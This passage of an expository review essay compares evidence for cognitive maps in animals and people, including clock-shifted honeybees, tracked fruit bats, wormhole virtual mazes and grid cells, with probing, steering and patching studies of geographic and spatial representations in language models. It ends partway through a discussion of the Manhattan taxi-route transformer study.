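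The disagreement matters most for animals that can subtract one remembered position from another. Suppose a bee has learned that two feeding sites are both 300 metres north of the hive, one 200 metres to the west and the other 200 metres to the east. Subtracting the first position from the second gives a flight of 400 metres due east between the sites, which the bee may never have made. Bennett mentions a model of this kind, based on remembered views with directions attached, which its inventors offered as a simpler alternative to a map. But *The internal maps of insects* argues that an insect whose stored directions share one starting point and one compass has a true geometric map, at least implicitly. *Unpacking the navigation toolbox* considers such "vector maps" halfway to a full map, since they don't represent the whole space in a common frame.

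Some recent experiments treat path integration as the basis of a map. In *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice*, mice learned the way from home to one food site, then to another, and could travel between the two without training on that route. In *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* (2024), Patel, Roberts and colleagues found that walking bumblebees can store several path-integration vectors in long-term memory and recall them at a familiar place. Bennett's criteria would exclude the mice's shortcut as evidence of a map because path integration could explain it, which is nearly the same reason the experimenters count it as a map.

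### Honeybees with the wrong time

When researchers catch a honeybee on its way home from a feeder and release it somewhere else, it first flies the direction and distance that would have taken it home from the feeder. It finds no hive there, changes course and usually gets home. Researchers disagree about how it chooses the second course.

In *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, Cruse and Wehner (2011) modelled an insect that has separate memories of landmarks and no map linking them. In their model, each landmark comes with an instruction such as "fly north-east for 100 metres", and a lost bee can combine the instructions for the landmarks it recognises. The bee takes its directions from the sun and uses its internal clock to correct for the sun's movement.

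That dependence on the clock makes the model testable. In *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map*, Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014) anaesthetised bees for six hours to delay their clocks. If a bee navigated by stored compass directions, the delay would shift those directions by a large angle, but a bee using a map of the terrain could still get home.

Radar tracks showed that the anaesthetised bees' first flights pointed 62° away from those of the control bees. Yet 19 of the 24 anaesthetised bees reached the hive, compared with 11 of 13 controls, and those 19 took about as long as the controls that returned.

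With so few bees, finding no difference is weak evidence that there is none. Cheeseman and colleagues therefore calculated how many times better "no effect" predicted the return rates than alternatives did. The ratio was 3.5 when the alternative allowed anything from no effect to severe damage, but only 1.05 when it allowed the anaesthetic to lower the return rate by at most 20%, so in that case the data hardly favoured either hypothesis. But the compass model predicted that the bees would get badly lost, and the experiment is evidence against that.

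The reply, *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees* (2014) by Cheung, Collett and colleagues, objected that the experiment had tested only one alternative to a map. Insects can also compare what they see with remembered views and move to reduce the mismatch, which requires neither a compass nor a map. Cheung and colleagues reconstructed the site's skyline at roughly a bee's resolution. They then rotated the panorama from each of two release points to find where it best matched the view from the feeder towards the hive. The best match lay close to the direction of the hive, so a bee could have flown home by turning until the two views matched.

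They also questioned the first flights, because the direction expected from a delayed clock was also the direction of the feeder. The anaesthetic might therefore have erased the bees' record of their journey instead of shifting their compass.

The reconstruction is also incomplete, because it used the release points of a second experiment, where a line of bushes was visible. The figures above come from a site where almost nothing rose more than 2° above the horizon. Cheung and colleagues answer that bees also remember the ground below them. Views could therefore have guided the bees, but neither side has shown what did. Dhein (2023), in *The cognitive map debate in insects*, describes the argument as decades long and still going on. In the terms used for language models, Cheeseman and colleagues controlled well for one shortcut, but their conclusion required controls for all of them.

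### Fruit bats over several years

Ruling out the first of Bennett's explanations in wild animals mainly requires good records of where they have been. In *Cognitive map–based navigation in wild bats*, Toledo, Shohami and colleagues (2020) tracked 172 Egyptian fruit bats over four years, using a system that could follow dozens at once. They recorded more than 18 million positions over a total of 3,449 nights. They also mapped the area's fruit trees and moved some bats to new starting points. The bats flew in long, straight lines to particular trees, often by shortcuts, and seldom searched at random.

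In a summary for TheScienceBreaker, the team says that the shortcuts were as straight as other flights, and that one bat took a new one more than five months after tracking began. That bat could still have flown the same route before it was tagged. Harten and colleagues avoided this problem in *The ontogeny of a mammalian cognitive map in the real world*, also published in 2020, by following young bats from their first flight outdoors. They also found original shortcuts.

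Path integration explains these flights poorly, because many shortcuts neither began nor ended at the roost. Steering by familiar landmarks is harder to rule out. Toledo and colleagues used simulations and analyses of the flight paths to reject strategies without a map, but a bat high above open country can see a long way. A bat that steers by a distant hill it knows from other angles fits Bennett's description of landmark recognition, though Harten and colleagues would probably call the same ability a visual map.

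### A maze that no flat plan can show

Even researchers who agreed that animals have maps usually assumed what kind of maps they were. *New Approaches to 3D Vision* recounts that John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel, in their 1978 book on the hippocampus, wrote that the metric of the cognitive map is Euclidean. A Euclidean map has a single set of coordinates, and all its distances and angles are consistent with one another.

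The main alternative is a labelled graph, a network of places and paths in which each path has a rough length and each junction a rough angle. These labels needn't be geometrically consistent. Someone might believe that the bakery is 5 minutes from the church, the church 5 minutes from the station, and the bakery 12 minutes from the station by the most direct street. A graph can contain all three distances, although no Euclidean map can. In *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, Chrastil and Warren (2014) found that people in a new environment usually chose the shorter of two routes through the same number of places, so they learn something about path lengths.

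In an ordinary town, a graph and a map make almost the same predictions, so *Wormholes in virtual space* (Warren, Rothman and colleagues, 2017) used a virtual hedge maze in which their predictions differ. Participants walked through the maze wearing headsets. Two hidden "wormholes" moved them 6 or 10 metres through the maze and rotated the maze by 90° around them, without any visible jump. The training also included direct paths from a home position to each of eight objects, so participants had the information to learn the objects' actual positions.

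In the test, the hedges vanished and participants walked straight towards a remembered object. A correct Euclidean map predicts no systematic error near the wormholes, and a labelled graph predicts an error of 45°. The average error was 37°, compared with 4° in a normal maze. In a second experiment, participants put neighbouring objects in the wrong order in two-thirds of cases. Nobody in the first experiment and only one of the 11 participants in the second reported anything strange about the maze.

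Warren and colleagues concluded that people have a labelled graph and no consistent map. But they had compared the graph with an undistorted map, which is easy to rule out. Baumann and Mallot (2023), in *Metric information in cognitive maps*, took the distances and angles that a walker would experience in the maze and searched for the flat layout that best fit them all. In the first experiment, directions read from this layout differed from people's choices by 15° on average, and those from the graph by 12°. In the second, the averages were 2° for the layout and 6° for the graph. The layout and the graph did not differ significantly in either experiment.

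Baumann and Mallot prefer the distorted map, partly because it takes 82 numbers to specify and the graph takes 162. This argument is weaker than it sounds because most of these numbers came from the maze and were not adjusted to fit people's choices. Their search also found two layouts, and they reported the one that matched people better, although it matched the maze worse. So the wormhole data rule out an accurate flat map, but not a distorted one. Glennerster (2020), in *Pointing Errors in Non-Metric Virtual Environments*, tested a distorted map against a rival model in another wormhole experiment. The rival, in which separate regions could also rotate independently, fitted better.

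A different impossible space gave nearly the opposite result. McAvan and McNamara (2026), in *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments*, had people walk between two virtual rooms that secretly overlapped by a metre. When they placed the objects on a plan, their layouts matched ordinary side-by-side rooms (R² of 0.86) better than the rooms they had walked through (0.75). They also made large errors when pointing to objects whose directions the overlap had reversed. They seem to have mentally compressed the rooms so that both fitted into the building.

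The drawing tasks are somewhat unreliable evidence of a mental map, because a sheet of paper gives every object one position, whatever is in the person's head. Participants in the wormhole maze also drew tidy plans without crossed paths, although the maze cannot be drawn flat without crossings. A linear probe imposes a similar constraint on a language model. Even if the model stored only inconsistent relations between neighbouring towns, the probe would return one latitude and one longitude for each, and the inconsistencies would look like ordinary error. Asking for the direction between many pairs of places, as in the shortcut test, could reveal them.

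### Cells that look like maps

Even recording directly from the brain may not settle such questions. *Adapting hippocampus multi-scale place field distributions in cluttered environments optimizes spatial navigation* dates the first report of place cells, the hippocampal neurons that fire at particular locations, to 1971. Researchers later found grid cells in a neighbouring region. *Biologically-Based Computation* explains that each grid cell fires at many points, arranged like the centres of hexagonal tiles. *Exploring the Structure of Spatial Representations* describes this regular spacing as encoding direction and distance, but a seminar abstract on World Wide notes that a trapezoidal enclosure distorts the pattern.

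A regular pattern can also come from compression, as Dordek and colleagues showed in 2016 in *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs using non-negative principal component analysis*. They simulated place cells and computed the principal components of the cells' activity. The components were waves, as they are for months and US states. When they allowed only positive connections, like those from excitatory neurons, the patterns became hexagonal.

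The arithmetic of adding waves suggests why. In an open space, waves of the same length account for equal variance whatever their direction, so the analysis can mix them freely. A single wave ranges from −1 to 1, and the sum of two waves at right angles ranges from −2 to 2. The sum of three waves at 60° to one another can range from −1.5 to 3, with its peaks in a hexagonal pattern. Because its troughs are only half as deep as its peaks are high, this sum loses the least when negative values are forbidden.

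The rat may still use grid cells to measure distance, but hexagonal firing patterns alone can't establish that, because a network that only summarises the activity of its place cells could produce them too.

In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (2022), Gardner and colleagues tested the more specific prediction that the combined activity of related grid cells forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Grid cells are grouped into modules, and the cells in each module have firing patterns with the same spacing and orientation. When a rat walks one grid spacing in either of two directions, the module's combined activity returns to its starting state, so the possible states should form a torus. The researchers recorded hundreds of grid cells and used a method that counts loops and cavities in a cloud of points. They found the two loops and one cavity of a torus, and this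 structure persisted across environments and during sleep, when the rat was not moving through any space.

This method needs no target coordinates, and stretching the surface doesn't change the number of loops or cavities. It could in principle distinguish between the layouts proposed for places in language models, since a flat map has no loops or cavities, an open cylinder has one loop, and a globe has one cavity and no loops. But the analyst still has to make choices, as Gardner and colleagues did when they first reduced the activity to six principal components. The method also needs a dense cloud of points, which no list of cities can provide across the Pacific.

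Neither the torus nor the hexagons show what the brain does with these cells. Luo, Mok and Love raised this problem in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*. They took networks built to recognise objects in photographs, with no navigation task, and showed them views from positions in a virtual room. Many of the networks' units passed the usual tests for place cells, border cells (which respond near walls) and head-direction cells (which respond when the viewer faces a certain way). Networks with random weights also contained such units.

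Luo, Mok and Love then excluded the units that looked most spatial and could still decode position from the rest almost as well. A unit can therefore look like a place cell without having any special role, even in carrying information about place. Nearby positions in a room produce similar views, and almost any network that processes those views will preserve some of that similarity. The standard tests for a place cell therefore can't establish whether it is useful, though place cells may still be useful to rats, which, unlike these networks, have to find their way around. The same caution applies to the neurons that Gurnee and Tegmark found in Llama-2 by searching for a match to latitude.

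### What carries over to language models

For a language model, the nearest equivalent of taking a shortcut is answering a question about two places whose relation the training text never states, such as the direction from one small town to another in a different country. Bennett's explanations then have fairly exact counterparts in language models.

| Problem | In animals | In language models |
|---|---|---|
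| The route is not new | A bat flew it before it had a tag | Some text gives the answer |
| The subject combines known steps | An ant adds up its own movements | The model chains stated relations, such as "B is east of A" and "C is east of B" |
| A rough cue is enough | A bee heads for a familiar skyline | Country names or word associations give the direction |
| The apparatus produces the pattern | Untrained rats prefer the same paths | A probe works on an untrained network |
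| The experimenter supplies the geometry | People draw on a flat sheet | A probe predicts latitude and longitude |

The second row raises the same question as the subtracting bee. A model that correctly chains a few stated relations for any two towns might have a labelled graph, and whether that counts as a map depends on the definition.

The comparison is limited because a rat learns a place by moving through it, while a language model learns about a place such as Oslo from text. A rat's place cells fire as it moves, but the model has no movements of its own to add up into a position. Finding units in the model that resemble place cells or grid cells would not show that they do the same job. An animal may also die if it can't find its way home, while geography is only a small part of what a language model has to predict.

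In other respects, people who study language models have an easier task. A rat is new to the sunburst maze only once, but a model with fixed weights can answer the same question a thousand times without learning from it. If the model's training data is public, researchers can search it for the answer, although they may miss a paraphrase. Gardner and colleagues could record a few hundred grid cells at once only after years of advances in electrodes, while anyone with a language model's weights can record every unit. Unlike researchers who study bats, they can also change a single direction in the residual stream, leave everything else as it was and ask the question again.

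## Testing whether a language model uses the map

To test whether a network uses what a probe reads, a researcher changes an activation partway through the computation, runs the remaining layers and compares the new output with the original. If later layers use latitude, raising the latitude encoded for a city should change the answers that depend on it, in the right direction and by roughly the right amount. It should not change other answers.

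### Shifting, erasing and copying

Steering shifts an activation along a chosen direction. In the invented example from the first section, Cairo had the activation (1, 2, −0.5) and the latitude weights were (12, 4, 8). Adding (1.61, 0.54, 1.07), a multiple of those weights, raises the predicted latitude from 30° to 60°. It also moves the predicted longitude 4° west, because the latitude and longitude weights aren't at right angles. In a real model, the shift may also disturb quantities that nobody has fitted a probe for.

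A researcher can also erase a direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies the direction that separates one language from another, does this with the formula

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d) d,

where h is the activation, μ is the average activation and d is a direction of length 1. Every place ends up with the average value along d, so a probe that reads only that direction would put Oslo and Kampala at the same latitude. If the output stays the same, the network may have no use for the direction, or it may hold the same information elsewhere. Barenholtz erased the directions spanned by country names from static word vectors, which hurt a coordinate probe more than erasing those of matched random words. That shows what the probe relied on, but static vectors have no later layers that could use a map.

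The third method, activation patching, copies an activation from one prompt into the model's run on another. The copied activation is at least one the network actually produces. But activations for Cairo and Oslo differ in much more than position, including language, climate and country name, and patching transfers all of these differences.

### Why an output can change for other reasons

A large enough edit to a network's activations, in any direction, will damage its answers. The usual control is therefore an edit of the same length in a random direction, which in thousands of dimensions is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the one under test. The tested direction can easily have a larger effect than this control. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that models are more sensitive to changes along some directions than others, even when the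 length of the activation stays constant.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows how much the choice of control matters. In a Qwen model, the steering vector for the intended task had a normalised effect of 0.54, compared with 0.18 for a random direction of the same length and 0.67 for a vector made for a different task. In a Llama model, none of the comparison directions reproduced the effect. For geography, a fair comparison would use directions that carry other facts about cities, such as population.

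The edit may also supply the answer directly. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes edits to a property of the input from edits that target the prediction. If a vector makes the model write "Egypt", it may have changed where the model places the city, or it may only have made the word "Egypt" more likely. Asking about the time zone, the nearest sea and the hemisphere would help show which happened, since those answers depend on the same position but use different words.

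Adding noise is a cruder test. Tiblias and colleagues found that noise in the few dimensions they had fitted to calendar dates lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on questions about dates, while noise in fewer than 100 random dimensions had no detectable effect. The model therefore depends on whatever distinguishes one date from another in the fitted dimensions. The test doesn't show that it depends on the circle the dates lie on, because noise would also scramble dates stored as unrelated labels. Tiblias and colleagues did not repeat the test on cities.

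### Editing the position of a city

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tried to settle the question Gurnee and Tegmark had left open. They used two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, with 1.5 and 1.3 billion parameters. They fitted probes for latitude and longitude, then used the gradient of the probe's error to find the direction in which a small change to a city's activation reduces that error fastest. Repeated steps in this direction bring the activation to a point where the probe outputs the city's true coordinates, and steps in the opposite direction move it further away.

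In their first test, the researchers trained a classifier to predict a city's country from the model's last layer. In GPT-Neo, its accuracy rose when they edited an earlier layer towards the city's true coordinates and fell when they edited it away from them, while random noise made no difference. The edit therefore affected the last layer in a way that the classifier could use. However, the classifier is not part of the model. Editing towards the true coordinates also adds information, because the researchers know where each city is and its coordinates nearly determine its country.

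Chen and colleagues then edited the model's representation of Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change its final answer. On a world map, the changes ranged from increases in the west to decreases in the east. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has learned a world model of space.

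A model with only country labels could produce the same pattern. In the earlier three-country code, with one entry each for Norway, Egypt and Uganda, a latitude probe with a constant of 31 would have weights of about 33, −4 and −30. To move a Norwegian town to Egypt's latitude of 27°, the smallest edit along these weights gives (0.38, 0.07, 0.55). The probe's output is then 27°, but the largest entry is Uganda's. The edit changed each entry according to how far south its country lies, and that geographic pattern came from the probe's weights. A map of the changes is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a map. A better test would be whether the scores peak at the target, with Argentina rising more than countries that lie beyond it in the same direction.

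The second test used GPT-Neo's own output. Chen and colleagues gave the model unfinished sentences of the form "[city] is located in the country of", edited its representation of the city's last token at layer 12, and recorded the next word.

| Change after 80 steps | Towards the true position | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | +0.0018 | −0.50 |
| Share with the correct answer in the top five | +0.0035 | −0.70 |
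| Average score (logit) of the correct answer | +0.01 | −9.25 |

They suggest that the model was already close to its best, so more accurate coordinates could hardly help. The procedure also moves activations much further away from the truth than towards it. Suppose the probe minimises squared error and each step changes the error by 5%. Eighty steps towards the truth shrink an error of 10° to 0.2°, while 80 steps away enlarge it to almost 500°, which is outside the range of real coordinates. An activation that far from normal could ruin the answer whatever the direction represented. Adding random noise of the same size would have tested this, but they report that comparison only for the classifier.

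Williams cites the experiment as an example of the intervention needed to show that a network exploits a structural correspondence. He adds that both models had only been pre-trained on text, so in his view even a clean result would not settle whether the structure represented the world or the text.

Later experiments that edit latitude and longitude in larger models are hard to find. The closest is a study of distance, *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, by De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026). They gave Gemma 2 2B sentences about 249 British places, in two versions. One said that the place was "near the city of", and the other gave a distance between five and a thousand miles. They copied activations from the "near" version into the model's run on the distance version, five layers at a time, and measured how much closer the next-word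 predictions came to those for "near".

The copy had a strong effect in the first layers at the last word of the number, such as "hundred" in "two hundred miles". De Sabbata and colleagues think it disrupted the model's processing of the number, which left "near" to guide the answer. The effects were weaker and more spread out at "miles" and "from", where one might expect to find the spatial relation. The two sentences also don't align token by token, because "near" is one token and every distance takes at least two. De Sabbata and colleagues call the results preliminary.

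### Editing positions that a prompt describes

Other researchers state the positions in the prompt, so the test does not depend on geographic knowledge. They then know the correct answer exactly, and the model cannot get it from associations with place names.

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), Tehenan, Moya and colleagues gave a three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table". They found directions in the model's activations for six spatial relations. They then asked where the object was and added one of these directions to the last token's activation just before the model answered. The answer matched the added direction in 446 of 600 cases. It matched every time for "above", "below" and "left", but in only 79% of cases for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind".

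These directions clearly influence the answer, but the edit comes so late that it may act on the word more than on the object's position. The difference in how the model responds to steering toward "in front" and "behind" also suggests this, since a network that placed objects along one front–back axis should respond about equally to a push in either direction. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that phrases of several tokens are harder to steer, but "behind" is a single word. Their main results also don't compare these directions with random ones.

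They also tested whether relations add up, so that "above" plus "right" gives "above and right". In the full activation space, the sum pointed an average of 67° away from the vector for the combined relation, so it accounted for only about 16% of that vector's squared length. After they reduced the activations to a few principal components, the angle fell to 6°. The relations add up in that small space, but it leaves out most of what distinguishes the vectors.

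*From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025) tested whether language models could reach a goal on a five-by-five grid by moving one step at a time. Six prompt formats described the same positions, some with coordinates, some as a drawn grid and some in prose. Llama-3.1-8B reached the goal in 66% of trials with one of the coordinate formats, but in at most 30% with any grid or prose description.

In that model, 448 units tracked the horizontal coordinate in all six formats, and 286 predicted whether the next step would bring the player closer to the goal. Shuffling the units between formats reduced the second number to 12. The original 286 units look like good candidates for a spatial world model. No unit responded to one particular square in all six formats, as a place cell would.

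Martorell then silenced all 286 units. The success rate was 55%, compared with 59% for the intact model and 62% when the units that tracked position were silenced. If each figure comes from 100 trials, as in the main experiments, these differences could all be due to chance. The model did not need its most consistent spatial units, probably because many others carry similar information. Silencing every unit that predicted a good step in the best format, about 60% of the total, left the model unable to produce coherent actions. This isn't evidence of spatial processing either, because losing most of its units would prevent a network from doing almost any task.

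In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for one spatial representation that serves several tasks. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Arabic. The models had to work out one of three things: the relation between two objects after a chain of statements, a heading after several turns, or a final position after a series of moves, rotations and reflections. They had to answer immediately with a single letter. The table gives the English results for the instruction-tuned Qwen model.

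| Task | Correct answers (25% by guessing) | Best probe R² |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between objects | 49% | 0.37 |
| Heading after turns | 28% | about 0 |
| Position after moves | 62% | 0.40 |

Both successful probes did best in the middle layers, and their scores dropped sharply towards the final layers. (For the third task, one passage of the paper gives a peak of 0.25.) The model seems to compute part of the layout but not carry it through to the answer. Llama-3-8B shows even more clearly that a probe can read information that the answers don't reflect. Its best probe scores in English were 0.38 and 0.39, but it got at most 4% of the questions right. That is far worse than guessing, so it probably failed to answer with a bare letter.

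To test whether the model uses the map, An and colleagues changed one operation in a series, for example from "move left" to "move right", and copied the resulting activations into the original run. Copying at layers 14 to 18 shifted the answers towards the altered path, while copying at the last layers had little effect. The middle layers therefore hold something the answer depends on. It could be the position reached so far, or a record of the altered operation that later layers have yet to process.

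An and colleagues also split the activations into a large set of sparsely active features and removed the most spatial ones. This lowered accuracy by 14.5% on final positions and by 29% on headings, while removing non-spatial features had a negligible effect. The 29% drop is hard to interpret because accuracy on headings started at only 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the probes had found no heading information to remove. The tasks shared only 12 to 18% of their features. They conclude that the models' spatial representations affect behaviour but are fragmented and short-lived, unlike a cognitive map that serves many purposes.

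### A map drawn from answers

A researcher can also map a model's geography without opening it. In an informal experiment from 2025, the experimenter asked dozens of models about every point of a latitude–longitude grid, usually at intervals of two degrees. The prompt gave one pair of coordinates and told the model to answer only "Land" or "Water". The brightness of each pixel was

P(Land) / (P(Land) + P(Water)),

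so that a model which gave "Land" a probability of 0.6 and "Water" 0.2 would produce a pixel at 75%.

The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, answered "Land" for every location. At seven billion parameters, smooth blobs appeared roughly where the continents are, and the largest models of several families produced recognisable coastlines. These pictures are drawn from the model's own answers, so their geography doesn't come from a probe. But many of their features still come from how the question is asked and how the answers are drawn.

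| Feature of the image | Where it comes from | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Straight edges, a cut at 180° and a huge Antarctica | The projection, which gives each degree the same space | Draw the same answers on a globe |
| No detail below about 220 km at the equator | The two-degree grid | Use a finer grid for one region |
| A diagonal cross through points such as 40° N, 40° E | The prompt, which repeats a number there | Write the coordinates in another format |
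| All continents too large or too small | Possibly a preference for one of the two words | Reword the question so that the other answer means land |
| Only five shades in some images | Four sampled answers per point, where a provider hides the probabilities | Take more samples |

The remaining feature, the arrangement of the continents, does come from the model. A model that had only memorised the coordinates of towns should produce spots of land around them, but the blobs these models produce extend smoothly to points that probably appear in no text. This is some evidence for the claim about new cases, though the training text presumably includes long lists of places with their coordinates, and a network could learn to fill in the gaps from those.

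This test starts with coordinates and ends with a fact about the place, whereas a probe starts with a name and ends with coordinates. A model could be good at one and poor at the other, just as a person who can draw the world from memory may not know what lies at 40° N, 40° E. Later training also affects the result. A Qwen model tuned for programming produced a much worse map than the general model built on the same base.

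The experimenter chose the rectangle, so the images can't show whether the model's own layout is flat, but the model's errors might. Land crosses the 180° line in the far east of Russia, and a model with accurate knowledge will answer "Land" on both sides whatever its layout. If a less accurate model's answers form a blob of land that ends exactly at the line, the model is probably treating 179° E and 179° W as far apart.

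### Learning a layout from descriptions

Researchers seldom know which spatial facts a public language model's training text contained. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* avoids this problem by using an invented square map, 100 kilometres on each side, with 1,024 places. It trains a small Qwen model on statements that give the distance and direction from one place to another. The places have arbitrary labels, so the model can't infer their locations from their names.

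After training on 80% of the pairs, the model predicted distances for the remaining pairs with an average error of 0.11% and directions with an error of 0.79%. With only 40% of the pairs, the errors were 2.63% and 5.36%. The model can't have memorised these answers, but it could have combined two stated ones, like the bee that subtracts one remembered position from another. When training covers 80% of pairs, about 650 other places have a known distance and direction to both members of a typical unseen pair. At 40%, about 160 do. "Local" here means that each statement covers two places, and the paper mentions no limit on how far apart they are.

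The next experiment is better evidence that a model uses its map. Researchers trained models on the shortest routes between places, leaving out 200 places, and then asked for routes between those 200. A model that had first learned the layout from distances and directions put the start of the route 5 kilometres from the right place on average, and the end 10 kilometres away. Without that earlier training, both errors were about 50 kilometres. No route was exactly right in either case, but learning distances and directions still helped with a different task, which a store of separate answers about distances would not explain.

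When the researchers forced a model onto a different road partway through a route it had previously got right, the model chose a valid next road only 12% of the time. On undisturbed routes, a probe could read the model's current position with an R² of 0.99. The next section describes similar failures in a network trained on taxi routes.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of transfer into a general test called an inductive-bias probe. They adapt a trained network to small new datasets generated from a proposed world model and examine how it generalizes. Networks trained on planetary orbits predicted those orbits well but failed to apply Newton's mechanics when adapted to new physics tasks.

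A researcher could test whether a language model uses the map by training it on the claim that an invented bird lives in certain towns, and then asking about other towns. If the model extends the claim to nearby towns more than to distant ones, its learning follows the map.

### Moving a city across the 180° line

An editing experiment could also help decide between a flat map and a globe. The closest published work is on days and months. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, took questions such as "What is four months after January?" and averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations for each correct answer. They fitted a curve through the averages and replaced the model's activation with points along it. As they moved along the curve, the model's answers went through the days or months in order. When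 they moved along a straight line between two averages instead, probability jumped between non-adjacent days.

Part of this result follows from the method, because a curve drawn through the average activations for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday should produce those answers in that order. Wurgaft and colleagues got stronger evidence by running the experiment in reverse. They searched, without using the curve, for activations that would make the output change as naturally as possible, and the path they found bent in the same way.

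Nobody seems to have done anything similar with longitude, so this design is a proposal. Tokyo and San Francisco lie at similar latitudes, and San Francisco is 98° further east across the Pacific. A researcher could try to move Tokyo 98° east inside the model and then ask it which large cities are nearby. The edit should be a general rule for moving east, learned from other places, because adding the difference between Californian and Japanese activations would put the answer into the edit.

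To get such a rule, the researcher would collect pairs of places at similar latitudes, one 98° east of the other, leaving out pairs that cross the 180° line. The researcher would then fit the table R and the constants c in h′ = Rh + c so that the rule turns the first activation of each pair into the second. This form doesn't favour either layout, because moving east adds a constant on a flat map and is a rotation about the polar axis on a globe, the same for every starting point. New York serves as a check, because northern Greece lies 98° east of it and the move doesn't cross the 180° line.

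| What the activations contain | New York moved 98° east | Tokyo moved 98° east |
|---|---|---|
| Flat map | Cities in and around northern Greece | A longitude of 238°, off the edge of the map, so no Californian cities |
| Globe | Cities in and around northern Greece | Cities in California |
| Unrelated country labels | A mixture of southern European countries | Nothing definite, since no pair used for fitting starts in Japan |

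If the New York edit fails, the rule doesn't work and the result for Tokyo means nothing. If it succeeds, the researcher still needs the controls described above, including changes of the same size along directions that encode other facts about cities. The model's answers to questions unrelated to location should stay the same. The edit also has to cover every token of the name, at a layer before the original position has spread to the rest of the sentence.

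If the model gave Californian answers for Tokyo, that would be strong evidence against a flat map but, like the other tests at the 180° line, it wouldn't rule out a cylinder. To do that, the researcher would have to fit a second rule for moving north and use it to push a city such as Tromsø over the pole. The city would come down in Alaska on a globe but run off the top of a cylinder.

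## A worked case: the Manhattan taxi model

Nobody knows exactly what layout of the world a language model should contain, so when a map looks strange, it is hard to tell whether the model or the method is the cause. A network trained on taxi routes through Manhattan is easier to judge, because researchers can compare its map with the correct street plan. Two groups have studied the same network, and one concluded that its map was incoherent while the other found it highly faithful.

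The network has the architecture of GPT-2, but it learned from routes and not from language.

### Routes instead of sentences

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) represents Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. Each training sequence consists of the origin and destination, followed by the turns (such as "N NW E") and an end marker, with no coordinates or distances.

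They trained models on three kinds of route. The first set contained the shortest routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides. For the second, they added random traffic delays before computing the shortest routes. The third contained 91 million random walks, each with its end point as the destination.

All three models did well on the usual tests. They produced valid routes for 96 to 99% of unseen origin-destination pairs, and nearly every turn they ranked first was legal. A linear probe could also read the taxi's current intersection from the activations with 91 to 99% accuracy, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

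But legal turns are weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The researchers therefore looked for tests that such a program would fail.

### Drawing streets from a list of turns

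In one test, the researchers drew the map implied by each model's routes. They placed every intersection at its true location and had each model generate routes for 6,400 random origin-destination pairs. As long as a route stays legal, their algorithm draws the real streets.

Suppose the next turn is north, but no street leaves the intersection to the north. The algorithm then has to add one. It tries the intersections within half a mile and picks the one from which the rest of the route stays legal for longest. It draws the new street leaving north and then bending to reach that intersection, wherever it lies.

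For the random-walk model, the reconstructed map was a tangle of streets that pointed in impossible directions and crossed over one another. Vafa and colleagues had designed the algorithm to interpret the model's output charitably, and the map was tangled under every setting they tried. The model produced the illegal turns, but the algorithm determined where each false street ended.

The settings also affected which routes got onto the map. About a fifth of the model's routes, roughly 1,280, were invalid, but the algorithm failed to map 1,987. It must therefore have rejected several hundred valid routes, most likely because false streets had already used up the four exits allowed at each intersection. With eight exits and a limit of one mile, it failed to map 1,323.

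Vafa and colleagues tested whether isolated errors could explain the tangled map by taking valid routes and changing one direction at random in a fifth of them. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one. This rules out isolated mistakes in recording a turn, but the model could still have a correct map and track its position unreliably. After a single changed direction, the rest of the route still fits the true next intersection, so the algorithm can usually account for the error by adding a false street one block long. If the model instead continues with turns that suit another part of town, the algorithm has to search farther away for a place where they fit.

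### Detours and continuations

Vafa and colleagues also tested the models without drawing anything. In the detour test, they sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one and checked whether the taxi still reached its destination. In the compression test, they used pairs of routes that reached the same intersection and had the same destination. A model that has recovered the map should allow the same continuations after both routes. They sampled 30 continuations after one route, and the pair passed only if the model gave every move in them a probability above 1% after the other.

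| Training routes | Intersection read by probe | Compression score | Arrivals, 1% random detours | Arrivals, 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 74% |

The models trained on shortest routes are fragile, since forcing one turn in a hundred made many of their rides fail. The random-walk model was far more robust, but at a 75% detour rate, the share of its rides that arrived fell to 51% when each forced turn was the legal one it ranked lowest.

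The random-walk model's compression score of 0.50 is harder to interpret because the test is so strict. If each continuation runs to 80 moves, a pair involves 2,400 moves, and half of all pairs would fail even if only one move in about 3,500 fell below the threshold. The score also depends on the threshold. In a smaller run, it was 0.16 with a threshold of 10% and 0.99 with a threshold of one in a million. At the loosest threshold, however, the model also accepts many illegal moves, so using it doesn't solve the problem.

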